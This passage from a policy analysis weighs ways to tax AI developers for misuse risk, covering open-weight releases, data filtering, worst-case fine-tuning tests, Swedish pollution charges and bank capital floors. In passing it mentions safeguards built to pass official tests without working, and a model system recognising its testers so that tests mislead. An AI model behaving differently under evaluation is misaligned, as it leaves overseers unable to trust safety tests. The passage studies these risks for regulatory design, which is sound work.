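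A newer method may raise the cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also trained the model to suppress what medical knowledge it still picked up. In a model with one billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Twenty times $100 is only $2,000, but finding that much more good data could stop some groups.

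Filtering training data doesn't guarantee any effect on a model's capabilities. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared the model with one trained without that cut, they found no substantial difference in biology scores.

The evidence most relevant to the water-plant model is about hacking, and it is discouraging. Casper and colleagues see it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the skills that defenders need. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this before publishing the model. Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages of training and measured how often the model could write a working attack on software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the data succeeded on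 90.5 percent of tasks, and the version for release succeeded on 81.0 percent. Filtering thus reduced successes by about a tenth, before anyone had tried to train the skill back in.

### When the two bases nearly meet

Suppose data filtering is the only safeguard that lasts and it removes 20 percent of the water-plant model's hazard, about twice the effect Moonshot measured. The residual risk is then $160 million a year. A residual levy would rise from $20 million when the model was closed to $160 million, while a raw levy would stay at $200 million.

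The two levies might even be equal. If testers couldn't train the missing skill back into the model, the assessor would count its loss as a reduction in the raw hazard itself, and both levies would be $160 million.

The choice of base still affects whether the developer publishes the weights. Under a residual levy, the closed model costs the developer $60 million a year in safeguards and tax, while the open model costs $160 million in tax, plus a little for filtering. Publishing therefore has to be worth at least $100 million a year more to the developer than keeping the model closed. The open model also costs society that much more, before counting its benefits. Under a raw levy, the developer owes the same tax whether or not it publishes. A government that chose the raw base because it seemed stricter would give up its main financial influence over that decision.

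### Testing the worst version

To tax an open-weight model, an assessor has to estimate what a capable attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b before its release. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least $1 million for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as good as they could at biology and hacking.

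On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered version of gpt-oss beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model given the same access to a web browser. On hacking tests, every version of gpt-oss matched or fell below o3, and no model finished any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach "high" capability in either field.

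Wallace and colleagues list several reasons attackers might do better, including more varied training data and better tools. They also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what those models can do.

For a levy, one demanding test of this kind could replace much of the checking that a closed model needs. The assessor wouldn't have to time attacks on filters, investigate customers or plant false accounts, because it would give no credit for filters or customer checks. Developers would therefore gain nothing by designing a filter to pass the official test. They could still exaggerate how durable their data filtering was, and Tse and colleagues warn that current tests of durability can mislead reviewers. But once the weights are public, any university can repeat the test, and the developer can't treat outside testers differently from other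 users.

### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. In the worked case, 40 groups a year attack a town's water treatment, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds without the model, compared with 5 in 100 with the published weights. The $160 million figure assumes that the attackers don't already have a comparable model, and the release adds less harm if they do.

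| Success rate with the best weights already public | Success rate after the new release | Harm the release adds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (no useful model) | 5 in 100 | $160m |
| 3 in 100 | 5 in 100 | $80m |
| 4 in 100 | 5 in 100 | $40m |
| 5 in 100 | 5 in 100 | $0 |

This correction applies to both tax bases, since each measures how much difference the model makes to an attacker. For open-weight models, it can change the tax bill far more than the choice of base does.

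The assessor also has to decide which existing models to count. The fair comparison is with the help attackers can really get, and they can get only part of a closed model's help if it has good safeguards. Maier reports that Moonshot defended its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. But a release can add harm without advancing the frontier. If the water-plant model were already on sale with strong safeguards, 1.5 attempts in 100 would succeed. Publishing an equally capable model would raise this to 5 in 100 and add $140 million of harm.

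Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could each look like a small step but together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. Suppose ten releases each raise the success rate by 0.4 percentage points. Each adds $16 million a year, so a rule that exempted anything under $20 million would allow all ten, although together they add $160 million. A tax with no exempt amount handles this better than a pass mark, provided that each developer pays for its own step.

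### A gap of a few months

The gap between open and closed models affects how long safeguards on a closed model stay useful. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

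Open-weight models seem to be further behind the closed frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, was 6 to 7 months behind. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after that estimate. AISI had earlier put the hacking gap at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A levy should use the gap for the danger it taxes, since a model can be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind in hacking.

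Suppose the water-plant model stays closed, and six months later another company publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at attacking water plants. In those six months, strong safeguards prevent about $90 million of harm and cost $20 million, so they are worth having. After that, the 40 groups can use the public model, so the closed model's safeguards against misuse prevent very little. The charge for misuse of the closed model should then fall towards zero under either tax base. An assessor who revised the bill every two years would miss this change.

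The AI Office's Code already includes a rule of this kind. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one he could download. In the example, an equivalent rule would drop the $3 million charge for stolen weights.

The exemption covers only security, so a developer still has to assess and reduce the model's other risks. A levy would also need to compare models on specific dangerous capabilities rather than overall ability. A model that is weaker overall could still be better at attacking water plants, and its developer shouldn't escape the charge because a rival's public model is better at unrelated tasks.

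### One charge for years of harm

If a yearly levy went up, the developer of a closed model could improve its filters, turn away some customers or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. The prospect of yearly bills might still discourage a careless release, but only if the developer expected to still be in business to pay them, and a start-up might close two years after publishing a model. A single charge at publication, covering all the harm expected afterwards, avoids this problem.

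The amount depends heavily on how long the release makes a difference. If the added harm is $160 million in the first year and falls by a share δ each year after that, the total without discounting is

$160 million / δ

The charge is $320 million if harm halves every year, and $1.6 billion if it falls by only a tenth a year. If somebody else would have published equally useful weights six months later, the charge is $80 million, because the release only brings the harm forward. Every developer could say this about its rivals, so the tax office should accept the argument only with good evidence, such as a rival's announced release date.

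Harm could fall if waterworks repair their software or better models make this one obsolete. It could rise if cheaper computers bring in more attackers or people find better ways to use the model. The charge should allow for both possibilities. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new technique soon makes the public model three times as harmful. Expected harm in the first year is then nine-tenths of $160 million plus one-tenth of $480 million, or $192 million. A closed developer could withdraw the model if that happened, so its charge would need a much smaller allowance.

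Releasing a model in stages would make the estimate less of a guess. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, who include employees of Z.ai and of the safety organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. Under a levy, the developer would pay the lower, closed-model charge during the early stages, while the assessor learned how people used the model.

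Waiting would also reduce the final charge, since other public models might catch up and waterworks would have time to prepare. This gives developers a good reason to delay a dangerous release. It could also give each developer a reason to wait for another to release first, which would hurt people who rely on open models.

### Who pays when someone improves the model

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for any harm. Suppose a company in another country trains the published water-plant model further and puts its own version online. With that version, 7 attempts in 100 succeed instead of 5, which adds $80 million a year.

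If the original developer's charge was based on a good worst-case test, the developer has already paid for what a skilled team could be expected to bring out of the model. The modifier should pay for the additional $80 million if the test didn't predict it. The EU's Code takes a broadly similar approach. Under its transparency chapter, someone who modifies a general-purpose model and becomes the provider of the new version has commitments only for the modification.

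Charging for small changes would be a nuisance with little benefit. A hospital that adapts the model to summarise patients' notes adds nothing to the danger at water plants and should owe nothing. But someone who publishes a more dangerous version may well be anonymous, and then the government can collect only from the original developer. That is an argument for including other people's likely modifications in the developer's first charge, because the developer knows they will happen and is the last party that can prevent them.

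### Developers outside the country

The leading open-weight developers in late 2026, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese. Faivre and Cen warn that AI taxes can push activity into countries with lower taxes. The problem is harder for open weights, because a foreign developer's model can reach attackers everywhere even if the developer sells nothing in the country that imposes the tax. The government could tax local companies that host the model or build products on it, but this would mostly burden legitimate users, since an attacker could download the weights from somewhere else.

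Taxing only marginal risk makes the problem less serious for domestic developers. If Ergo is also behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in hacking, an attacker who can download Kimi gains little from Ergo, so Amazon should owe little for it. A levy on Ergo's full capability would charge Amazon for harm that would happen anyway, and might leave the country's users with only foreign open models. A marginal-risk levy would most affect a domestic company about to release a model more capable than any foreign open one. It would fail mainly when a foreign company makes the advance instead, because that company would pay nothing.

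### Whether the levy burdens openness unfairly

Critics of such a levy can point to benefits of open weights that developers don't get paid for. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, and AISI's transparency team uses open models for this. Companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model when its developer has no interest in doing so. Competition from open models also lowers prices. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

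If a charge for harm ignored such benefits, it would stop some releases that would be good for society overall. In the example, publication costs society $100 million a year more than keeping the model closed. If it brought other people $120 million of benefits a year, society would gain $20 million a year, but a developer that received none of those benefits would keep the model closed. A company with large cash reserves could pay a one-time charge of $320 million at release, but a university or a start-up could not, so the levy might also leave the best open models to the richest companies.

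But the people who drink the water didn't agree to take on more risk in exchange for cheaper AI. A residual levy charges an open-weight developer more, as it does a closed developer with poor filters, because other people face a greater risk. Exempting open models would also make the tax easy to avoid. A closed developer with basic safeguards could escape its $80 million bill by publishing the weights, which would double the expected harm. The EU is similarly cautious, exempting many open-source models from documentation duties but not those that pose systemic risk.

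Developers would owe almost nothing on most open-weight models, because better ones are already public. They might still have to prove that they owe so little, and few could afford a test on the scale of OpenAI's. The tax office could accept a simple comparison with existing public models and require the full test only from developers whose models are close to the most capable open-weight ones.

Defensive use is the only benefit that belongs in the estimate of harm. Waterworks could use the published model to find and fix flaws in their own software without sending details of their systems to an AI company. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old code that rarely gets a security review. If the waterworks' repairs cut attackers' success rate with the model from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100, the release would add $80 million of harm a year instead of $160 million. If the repairs cut it below 1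 in 100, the release would make the water supply safer.

Whether this happens depends on whether attackers or defenders act first. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser can update itself overnight, but a small town may take months to repair its pumps. An assessor should therefore give credit for defence only at the rate defenders can make repairs.

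It would be better for a government to pay for the other benefits separately, for instance through research grants or prizes for useful open models. It could then support openness without understating the risks. Developers could also give the weights only to approved researchers, which Tse and colleagues recommend considering for models of intermediate risk. If there were a 10 percent chance that one of these copies leaked at the start of the year, the expected harm from leaks that year would be $16 million. The developer would owe a tenth of the charge for full publication, plus an amount for misuse by the researchers themselves. Safety researchers would get much of what they need, but competitors and small businesses would get very little.

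## Combining a capability charge with a discount for proven safeguards

A levy can combine both bases. A government could charge every developer for its model's raw hazard, then grant a verified discount, which cuts the charge only by the part of a safeguard's effect that an independent tester has confirmed. Unlike a raw levy, this would give developers a reason to add safeguards and prove that they work. Sweden has charged power plants for pollution on this principle since 1992.

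### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns, and they acidify lakes and make air unhealthy. Sweden charges plants 50 kronor for each kilogram of these gases they emit if they produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year.

The Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) quotes the rule. A plant that measures its emissions continuously, with equipment that meets the agency's standards, pays for the emissions it measures. If the equipment fails, the plant may fill gaps of up to 1,440 hours (60 days) a year by assuming 1.5 times its measured emissions under comparable conditions. Otherwise, it pays as if it had emitted 250 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per megajoule of fuel.

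That assumption is harsh, at 0.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour of fuel. The average plant emitted 0.176 kilograms per megawatt-hour of useful energy in 2024, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the Swedish EPA's annual report on the charge. The assumed rate is about five times that average, even before counting the energy lost in turning fuel into useful heat or power. Nearly every owner chooses to measure, and only about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes that plants declared for 2024 came from the substitute rules.

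The agency keeps about 2 percent of the money for its costs and returns most of the rest to the same plants, in proportion to the useful energy they produce. The refund for 2024 was SEK 8.61 per megawatt-hour. A plant that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours and emits 0.1 kilograms for each would pay SEK 500,000 and get back SEK 861,000. If it stopped measuring, it would pay SEK 4.5 million and get the same refund, assuming it used one megawatt-hour of fuel for each one it produced. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, cite a measuring cost of SEK 140,000 to 193,000 per plant a year in the 1990s, so measuring was well worth the money.

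Emissions per unit of energy fell 40 percent in the first three years and were about 57 percent below their original level by 2024, though the agency says progress has stagnated since the 2010s. Total emissions from the plants stayed fairly constant up to 2007 because more plants joined the scheme and energy output grew 77 percent.

Each plant also has an emission limit in its permit, so the charge may not be the only reason emissions fell. But most plants cut emissions well below their limits. The charge France introduced in 1990 was about 1 percent of the Swedish rate, did not require continuous measurement, and had no measured effect.

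About a third of the early cuts cost plants little or nothing. Operators were already adjusting combustion to save fuel, and once they could see their emissions, they adjusted it to reduce those too. Checking AI safeguards might reveal similarly inexpensive improvements. For example, the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations would presumably have cost little to switch on once someone noticed.

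### Why the refund would not suit AI

Sweden refunds the money partly so that large plants don't lose business to small ones outside the scheme. The refund also makes a high charge politically possible by reducing opposition from the plants' owners. Less opposition would help an AI levy too, but a refund would work badly for it.

Useful energy has no obvious equivalent in AI. If the refund depended on revenue or tokens, it would subsidise sales of the models that the levy was meant to discourage. There are also too few leading developers. A firm with a share s of the industry's output gets back that share of every payment, including its own. If the charge is t per unit of harm, the firm's reward for preventing one more unit is only

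t × (1 − s)

When Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner did their study, no owner in Sweden had ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy, so plants kept at least 88 percent of the incentive. An AI developer with 40 percent of the market (an invented figure) would keep 60 percent. Their study also shows that a refund discourages firms from sharing better methods, because a rival's improvement shrinks everyone else's refund. A refund could likewise discourage AI companies from telling each other how to stop a new attack, which they should be encouraged to do.

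### Why a flue is easier to meter than a safeguard

The effect of AI safeguards is harder to measure than a plant's nitrogen oxide emissions. An instrument in the plant's flue can measure the emissions hour after hour. An accredited laboratory checks the instrument against its own measurements at least once a year, according to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*. An assessor of AI safeguards has to estimate how many attacks would have succeeded without them, because no instrument can count these. The estimate depends on the testers' skill and can change overnight when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

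Even measuring emissions from a flue can go wrong. The agency found that 19 plants had broken the measuring rules in 2024, mostly through poor monthly checks of their instruments. In 2018, several companies' measurements failed to qualify, and the calculated amounts used instead helped raise the scheme's average emissions per unit of energy by 7 percent from the year before.

The Swedish agency also organises comparisons to check that the laboratories measure correctly. An AI tax office could do the same by planting a weakness in a guarded model, giving the model to several teams of testers, and seeing which teams find the weakness.

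### What to assume when there is no evidence

Sweden's flat rate is fixed, but a default can also depend on which firms have certified their emissions. In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023) propose letting each firm pay tax either on its certified emissions or on the average emissions of the firms that haven't certified. The cleanest firms certify first, which raises the average for the rest and gives the next cleanest a reason to certify too.

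Suppose three AI developers have models with expected harm of $20 million, $80 million and $200 million a year. (All the AI figures in the examples here are invented.) The default charge starts at the average, $100 million. The first two developers certify to pay less, so the default rises to $200 million for the third.

For methane from the Permian Basin, an oil and gas field in Texas and New Mexico, Cicala and colleagues estimate that a flat tax on output would cut emissions by about 4 percent, while a tax on the emissions themselves would cut them by 80 percent. They think all the sites would probably certify under their voluntary scheme. But the government has to know the industry's total emissions to subtract the certified part and average the rest. Nobody knows the total expected harm from AI, so a levy would have to start from an estimate of each model's raw hazard instead.

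Under the European Union's carbon charge on imports, importers without verified data pay for a default value plus a surcharge of 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, according to the law firm O'Melveny. S&P Global describes the defaults as "intentionally punitive". An AI levy wouldn't normally need a surcharge, because raw hazard is already measured as if safeguards did nothing. It would need one if a developer refused to let testers examine the unguarded model, since the office would then be guessing at the raw hazard too.

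A default also gives a government some influence over foreign companies it can't inspect. A foreign developer that sells access to a closed model could turn testers away and pay the raw charge, or admit them and pay less.

### The floor under banks' own models

Banks' estimates of their own risk were too low when lower estimates saved them capital, and international rules now limit how much they can save. The limit applies to risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and other assets after multiplying each by a weight for its riskiness. A bank's capital must be at least 8 percent of this total, before extra buffers. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank that uses its own models has to take the higher of two figures:

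- the total from its own models
- 72.5 percent of the total from the standard methods that supervisors set

The second figure is the output floor. In the Committee's example, a bank's models give a total of 76 and the standard methods give 140. The floor is 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5, so the bank needs at least 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gives two reasons for restricting banks' use of their own risk models. Banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights, and nobody can reliably model the risk of some assets, such as loans that rarely default. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI safeguards.

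The floor can remove the reward for reducing risk. The bank in the example could move into safer loans and cut its modelled total from 76 to 60, but if the standard weights for the new loans were the same, it would need just as much capital as before. An AI developer that had reached the floor would similarly get no further discount for improving its safeguards.

Governments also face pressure to weaken floors. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the output floor was in effect in around 80 percent of its 27 member jurisdictions. But in March 2026, American regulators proposed rules without it. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) explains that the largest banks would use standardised methods for credit risk, which makes a floor less necessary for that risk.

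Banks could still use their own models for trading risk, but the standard result would cap the capital they need for it instead of setting a floor. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, objected to this in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) and warned that other countries would drop the floor too. In Europe, *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares several reform options and finds that making temporary relief permanent would cut capital requirements the most by 2033.

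### The discount formula

An AI levy could combine Sweden's burden of proof with the banks' floor:

levy = rate × H × max(floor, 1 − proven e)

H is the model's raw hazard, and proven e is the share of that hazard that safeguards have been shown to remove. The assessor sets proven e at the cautious end of the range that the tests support. The floor is the smallest share of the raw-hazard charge that a developer must pay, however effective its safeguards are.

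In the water-plant example, H is $200 million a year. Suppose the assessor credits strong safeguards with removing 80 percent of the harm when they actually remove 90 percent, and basic safeguards with removing 50 percent when they actually remove 60 percent. The table shows the result at a tax rate of 1 and a floor of 25 percent.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Share of harm credited | Levy | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
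|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Basic | $10m | 50% | $100m | $110m | $90m |
| Strong | $40m | 80% | $50m | $90m | $60m |

The developer chooses strong safeguards, which are also best for society. The developer pays $50 million, although only $20 million of expected harm remains. Caution about the evidence accounts for $20 million of the difference, and the floor accounts for the other $10 million.

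This overcharge stops some worthwhile models. With strong safeguards, a model is worth having if it earns more than $60 million a year, but the developer won't build it unless it earns more than $90 million. The loss is much smaller than under the raw levy, which stops any model that earns less than $200 million.

### How high to set the floor

A higher floor raises the cost of strong safeguards in the example but leaves the cost of basic ones at $110 million, as long as the floor is below 50 percent. With a floor of 35 percent, strong safeguards also cost $110 million in total: $40 million to run them and $70 million in tax. Above 35 percent, the developer prefers basic safeguards, and society loses $30 million a year. In general, when strong safeguards have reached the floor and basic ones haven't, the developer prefers strong ones only if

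floor < (1 − proven e of basic) − extra cost of strong / (rate × H)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 30/200, or 0.35. Copying the banks' 72.5 percent floor would be a serious mistake, because strong safeguards would then cost the developer $185 million in total, compared with $155 million for basic ones. A floor that high would make sense only if good safeguards removed little more than a quarter of the harm.

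The limit is lower for less dangerous models, because safeguards cost more relative to the tax they save. If the two sets of safeguards cost the same and work equally well on every model, the strong ones are worth their extra $30 million whenever H is above $100 million. With a 25 percent floor, developers buy them only when H is above $120 million. The resulting loss is small, at most $6 million a year for each model with H between $100 million and $120 million.

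These calculations give an upper limit for the floor. The best reason to have one at all is that the tests could be badly misleading, for example because the developer's system recognised the testers. If there is a chance w that the strong safeguards do nothing, and they otherwise leave 10 percent of the harm, the expected share left is

w + (1 − w) × 0.1

This equals 25 percent when w is one in six, and 35 percent when w is about 28 percent. A government that wanted a 25 percent floor would therefore need to believe about one in six sets of apparently strong safeguards is worthless. That seems too pessimistic for safeguards that skilled teams attack several times a year, but reasonable for customer checks that an assessor has only read about.

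It would be better to build this doubt into the whole discount than to use a hard floor. The share of H that a developer pays would then be

w + (1 − w) × (1 − proven e)

If w is 10 percent, a developer with 80 percent credited pays 28 percent of H, or $56 million. Raising its proven figure to 90 percent would save it $18 million a year. Under the 25 percent floor, the same improvement would save nothing. This version still has a floor, at 10 percent of H, but developers always have a reason to improve.

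A hard floor also does little to discourage cosmetic safeguards. The cosmetic filter described earlier costs $5 million and appears to stop 80 percent of the harm. With the same ten-point allowance for caution, the assessor would credit it with stopping 70 percent. The developer would then pay a charge of $60 million instead of the true $190 million. Including the filter, its total cost would be $65 million, which is $25 million less than with strong safeguards. If the office could collect only the missing tax, it would need a 19 percent chance of catching the filter to make it unprofitable. Without the floor, strong safeguards would cost $10 million less, and the office would need only about a 12 percent chance. The floor does limit what a developer can gain from an extreme exaggeration, such as a claim to stop 99 percent of attacks.

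If a government still wants a hard floor, it should apply it to the whole bill rather than to each kind of harm, as bank supervisors do. Suppose the $200 million consists equally of harm from hacking and from biological weapons, and the developer proves that 45 percent of the first and 5 percent of the second remain. It would owe $45 million plus $5 million, which is 25 percent of the total and so meets a 25 percent floor. A separate 25 percent floor for each harm would raise the biological charge to $25 million, and the developer would get no credit for cutting that harm from 25 percent to 5 percent.

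The floor could also fall over time. The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* instead raise the banks' floor from 50 percent in 2023 to 72.5 percent in 2028, which gives banks time to adjust. With an AI levy, the evidence is weakest at the start, so the tax office could begin with a cautious allowance for bad tests and reduce it if the tests predicted what attackers managed to do.

### Expiry, incidents and unpaid tax

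Every discount needs an end date. The assessor could set it according to how quickly the evidence goes out of date. After that date, the charge would return to the full raw-hazard rate unless the developer had passed a new test, so arranging the test would be the developer's problem. (If the office caused the delay, the old discount should continue.)

Losing the whole discount over a minor lapse would be excessive. The Swedish agency argues that it would be disproportionate to apply the flat rate because a plant couldn't explain a gap in its readings. Its rule for such gaps would work for AI too. If a developer lost its monitoring logs for 60 days, the assessor could multiply the remaining share of harm by one and a half for that period. For the model with strong safeguards, that share would rise from 20 to 30 percent, adding about $1.6 million to the year's bill. Losing the discount entirely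 for 60 days would add about $25 million. The gentler rule should apply only to missing evidence. If the filters were off, the developer should pay for the harm this made possible.

A serious incident, a public jailbreak or a large upgrade to the model should trigger a new test before the end date. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the assessor withdraws all credit until the developer fixes it. The developer then pays extra tax at a rate of $150 million a year, or about $410,000 a day. That adds up to $1.2 million if the repair takes three days and $12.3 million if it takes 30. Full withdrawal would be too harsh where attackers need months of access, but some daily charge would reward fast repairs. The incident itself should be the trigger, whoever reports it, and the extra charge for concealment would still apply.

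If a model fails a routine test, the office has to decide when its safeguards stopped working. It could assume that they failed just after the last successful test, unless the developer's records showed a later date. A developer that failed six months after its last successful test would owe $75 million more, and one that failed after a month would owe $12.5 million more. Careful developers would ask for frequent tests to limit the possible bill. Sweden's agency has similar reasons for proposing to check one property of the instruments every year instead of every three, because although few instruments fail, a long run of readings may be wrong when one does.

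Sweden can correct a charge up to six years later if the agency or the plant requests it. The agency held back SEK 20 million from the refund for 2024, about 3.5 percent of the year's charges, to pay for corrections and appeals. An AI tax office could likewise keep a reserve to repay developers it had overcharged.

The law would also have to say which mistakes justify reopening an old tax bill. A developer should owe back tax if its safeguards were worse than its evidence suggested, but not merely because researchers have since raised their estimate of how many groups want to attack waterworks. Developers can't control such estimates, and no bill would ever be final if every revision applied to past years.

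None of these rules helps much after a developer publishes a model's weights, so the assessor has to settle the discount for an open-weight model before publication.

### A two-part levy

A government could instead add a small charge on capability to a charge on residual risk. The small charge would cover the danger that a release spurs rivals to hurry. The levy would be

(a × H) + (rate × H × (1 − proven e))

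The rate of the capability charge is a. In the earlier example, the harm from spurring rivals was $30 million a year, or 15 percent of H. If a is 15 percent and the main rate is 1, a developer with strong safeguards pays $110 million in total: $40 million for the safeguards, $30 million for the capability charge and $40 million for residual risk. With basic safeguards, it pays $140 million.

Under the two-part levy, strong safeguards are $30 million cheaper than basic ones however high the capability charge is, because the developer pays that charge either way. Under the discount with a 25 percent floor, they are only $20 million cheaper. Like the floor, the capability charge guarantees a minimum payment, but the developer still saves tax with every proven improvement. The two-part levy therefore gives clearly better incentives than a hard floor.

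But it is fair only if the harm from racing is real and the capability charge roughly matches it. A charge on the model's advance over existing ones would match that harm better than a charge on H, and the developer of a model that only catches up would then pay no capability charge. In the example, the discount design overcharges a developer with strong safeguards by $30 million, which happens to equal the harm from racing, but it would overcharge a latecomer by the same amount.

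Both designs still give developers a reason to hide capability, though a much weaker one than a raw levy does. Halving the model's apparent raw hazard would save the developer with strong safeguards $25 million under the discount design and $35 million under the two-part levy.

### What three models would pay

The last comparison uses three models, each with a raw hazard of $200 million a year. The closed model is available to the public with strong safeguards, which leave $20 million of expected harm. The restricted model is available only to vetted customers and has a residual risk of $6 million, which includes the risk from those customers, possible theft and use inside the developer. Evidence about customers depends partly on judgement, so the assessor credits the restricted model's safeguards with removing 90 percent of the harm instead of 97 percent.

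The developer of the open-weight model filtered the training data, which removes 20 percent of the harm, and the assessor gives credit for half of that reduction. The assessor calculates its figures for the first year after release and assumes that no comparable model is already public.

Publishing the weights of the closed model would raise its tax by $130 million under the discount design and by $140 million under either the two-part levy or the residual levy. Limiting the closed model to vetted customers would save $14 million under the residual levy and $20 million under the two-part levy, but nothing under the discount design, because both models have already reached the floor.

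| Model | Share of harm credited | Raw levy | Residual levy, accurate evidence | Discount with 25% floor | Two-part levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, open to the public | 80% | $200m | $20m | $50m | $70m |
| Restricted to vetted customers | 90% | $200m | $6m | $50m | $50m |
| Open-weight | 10% | $200m | $160m | $180m | $210m |
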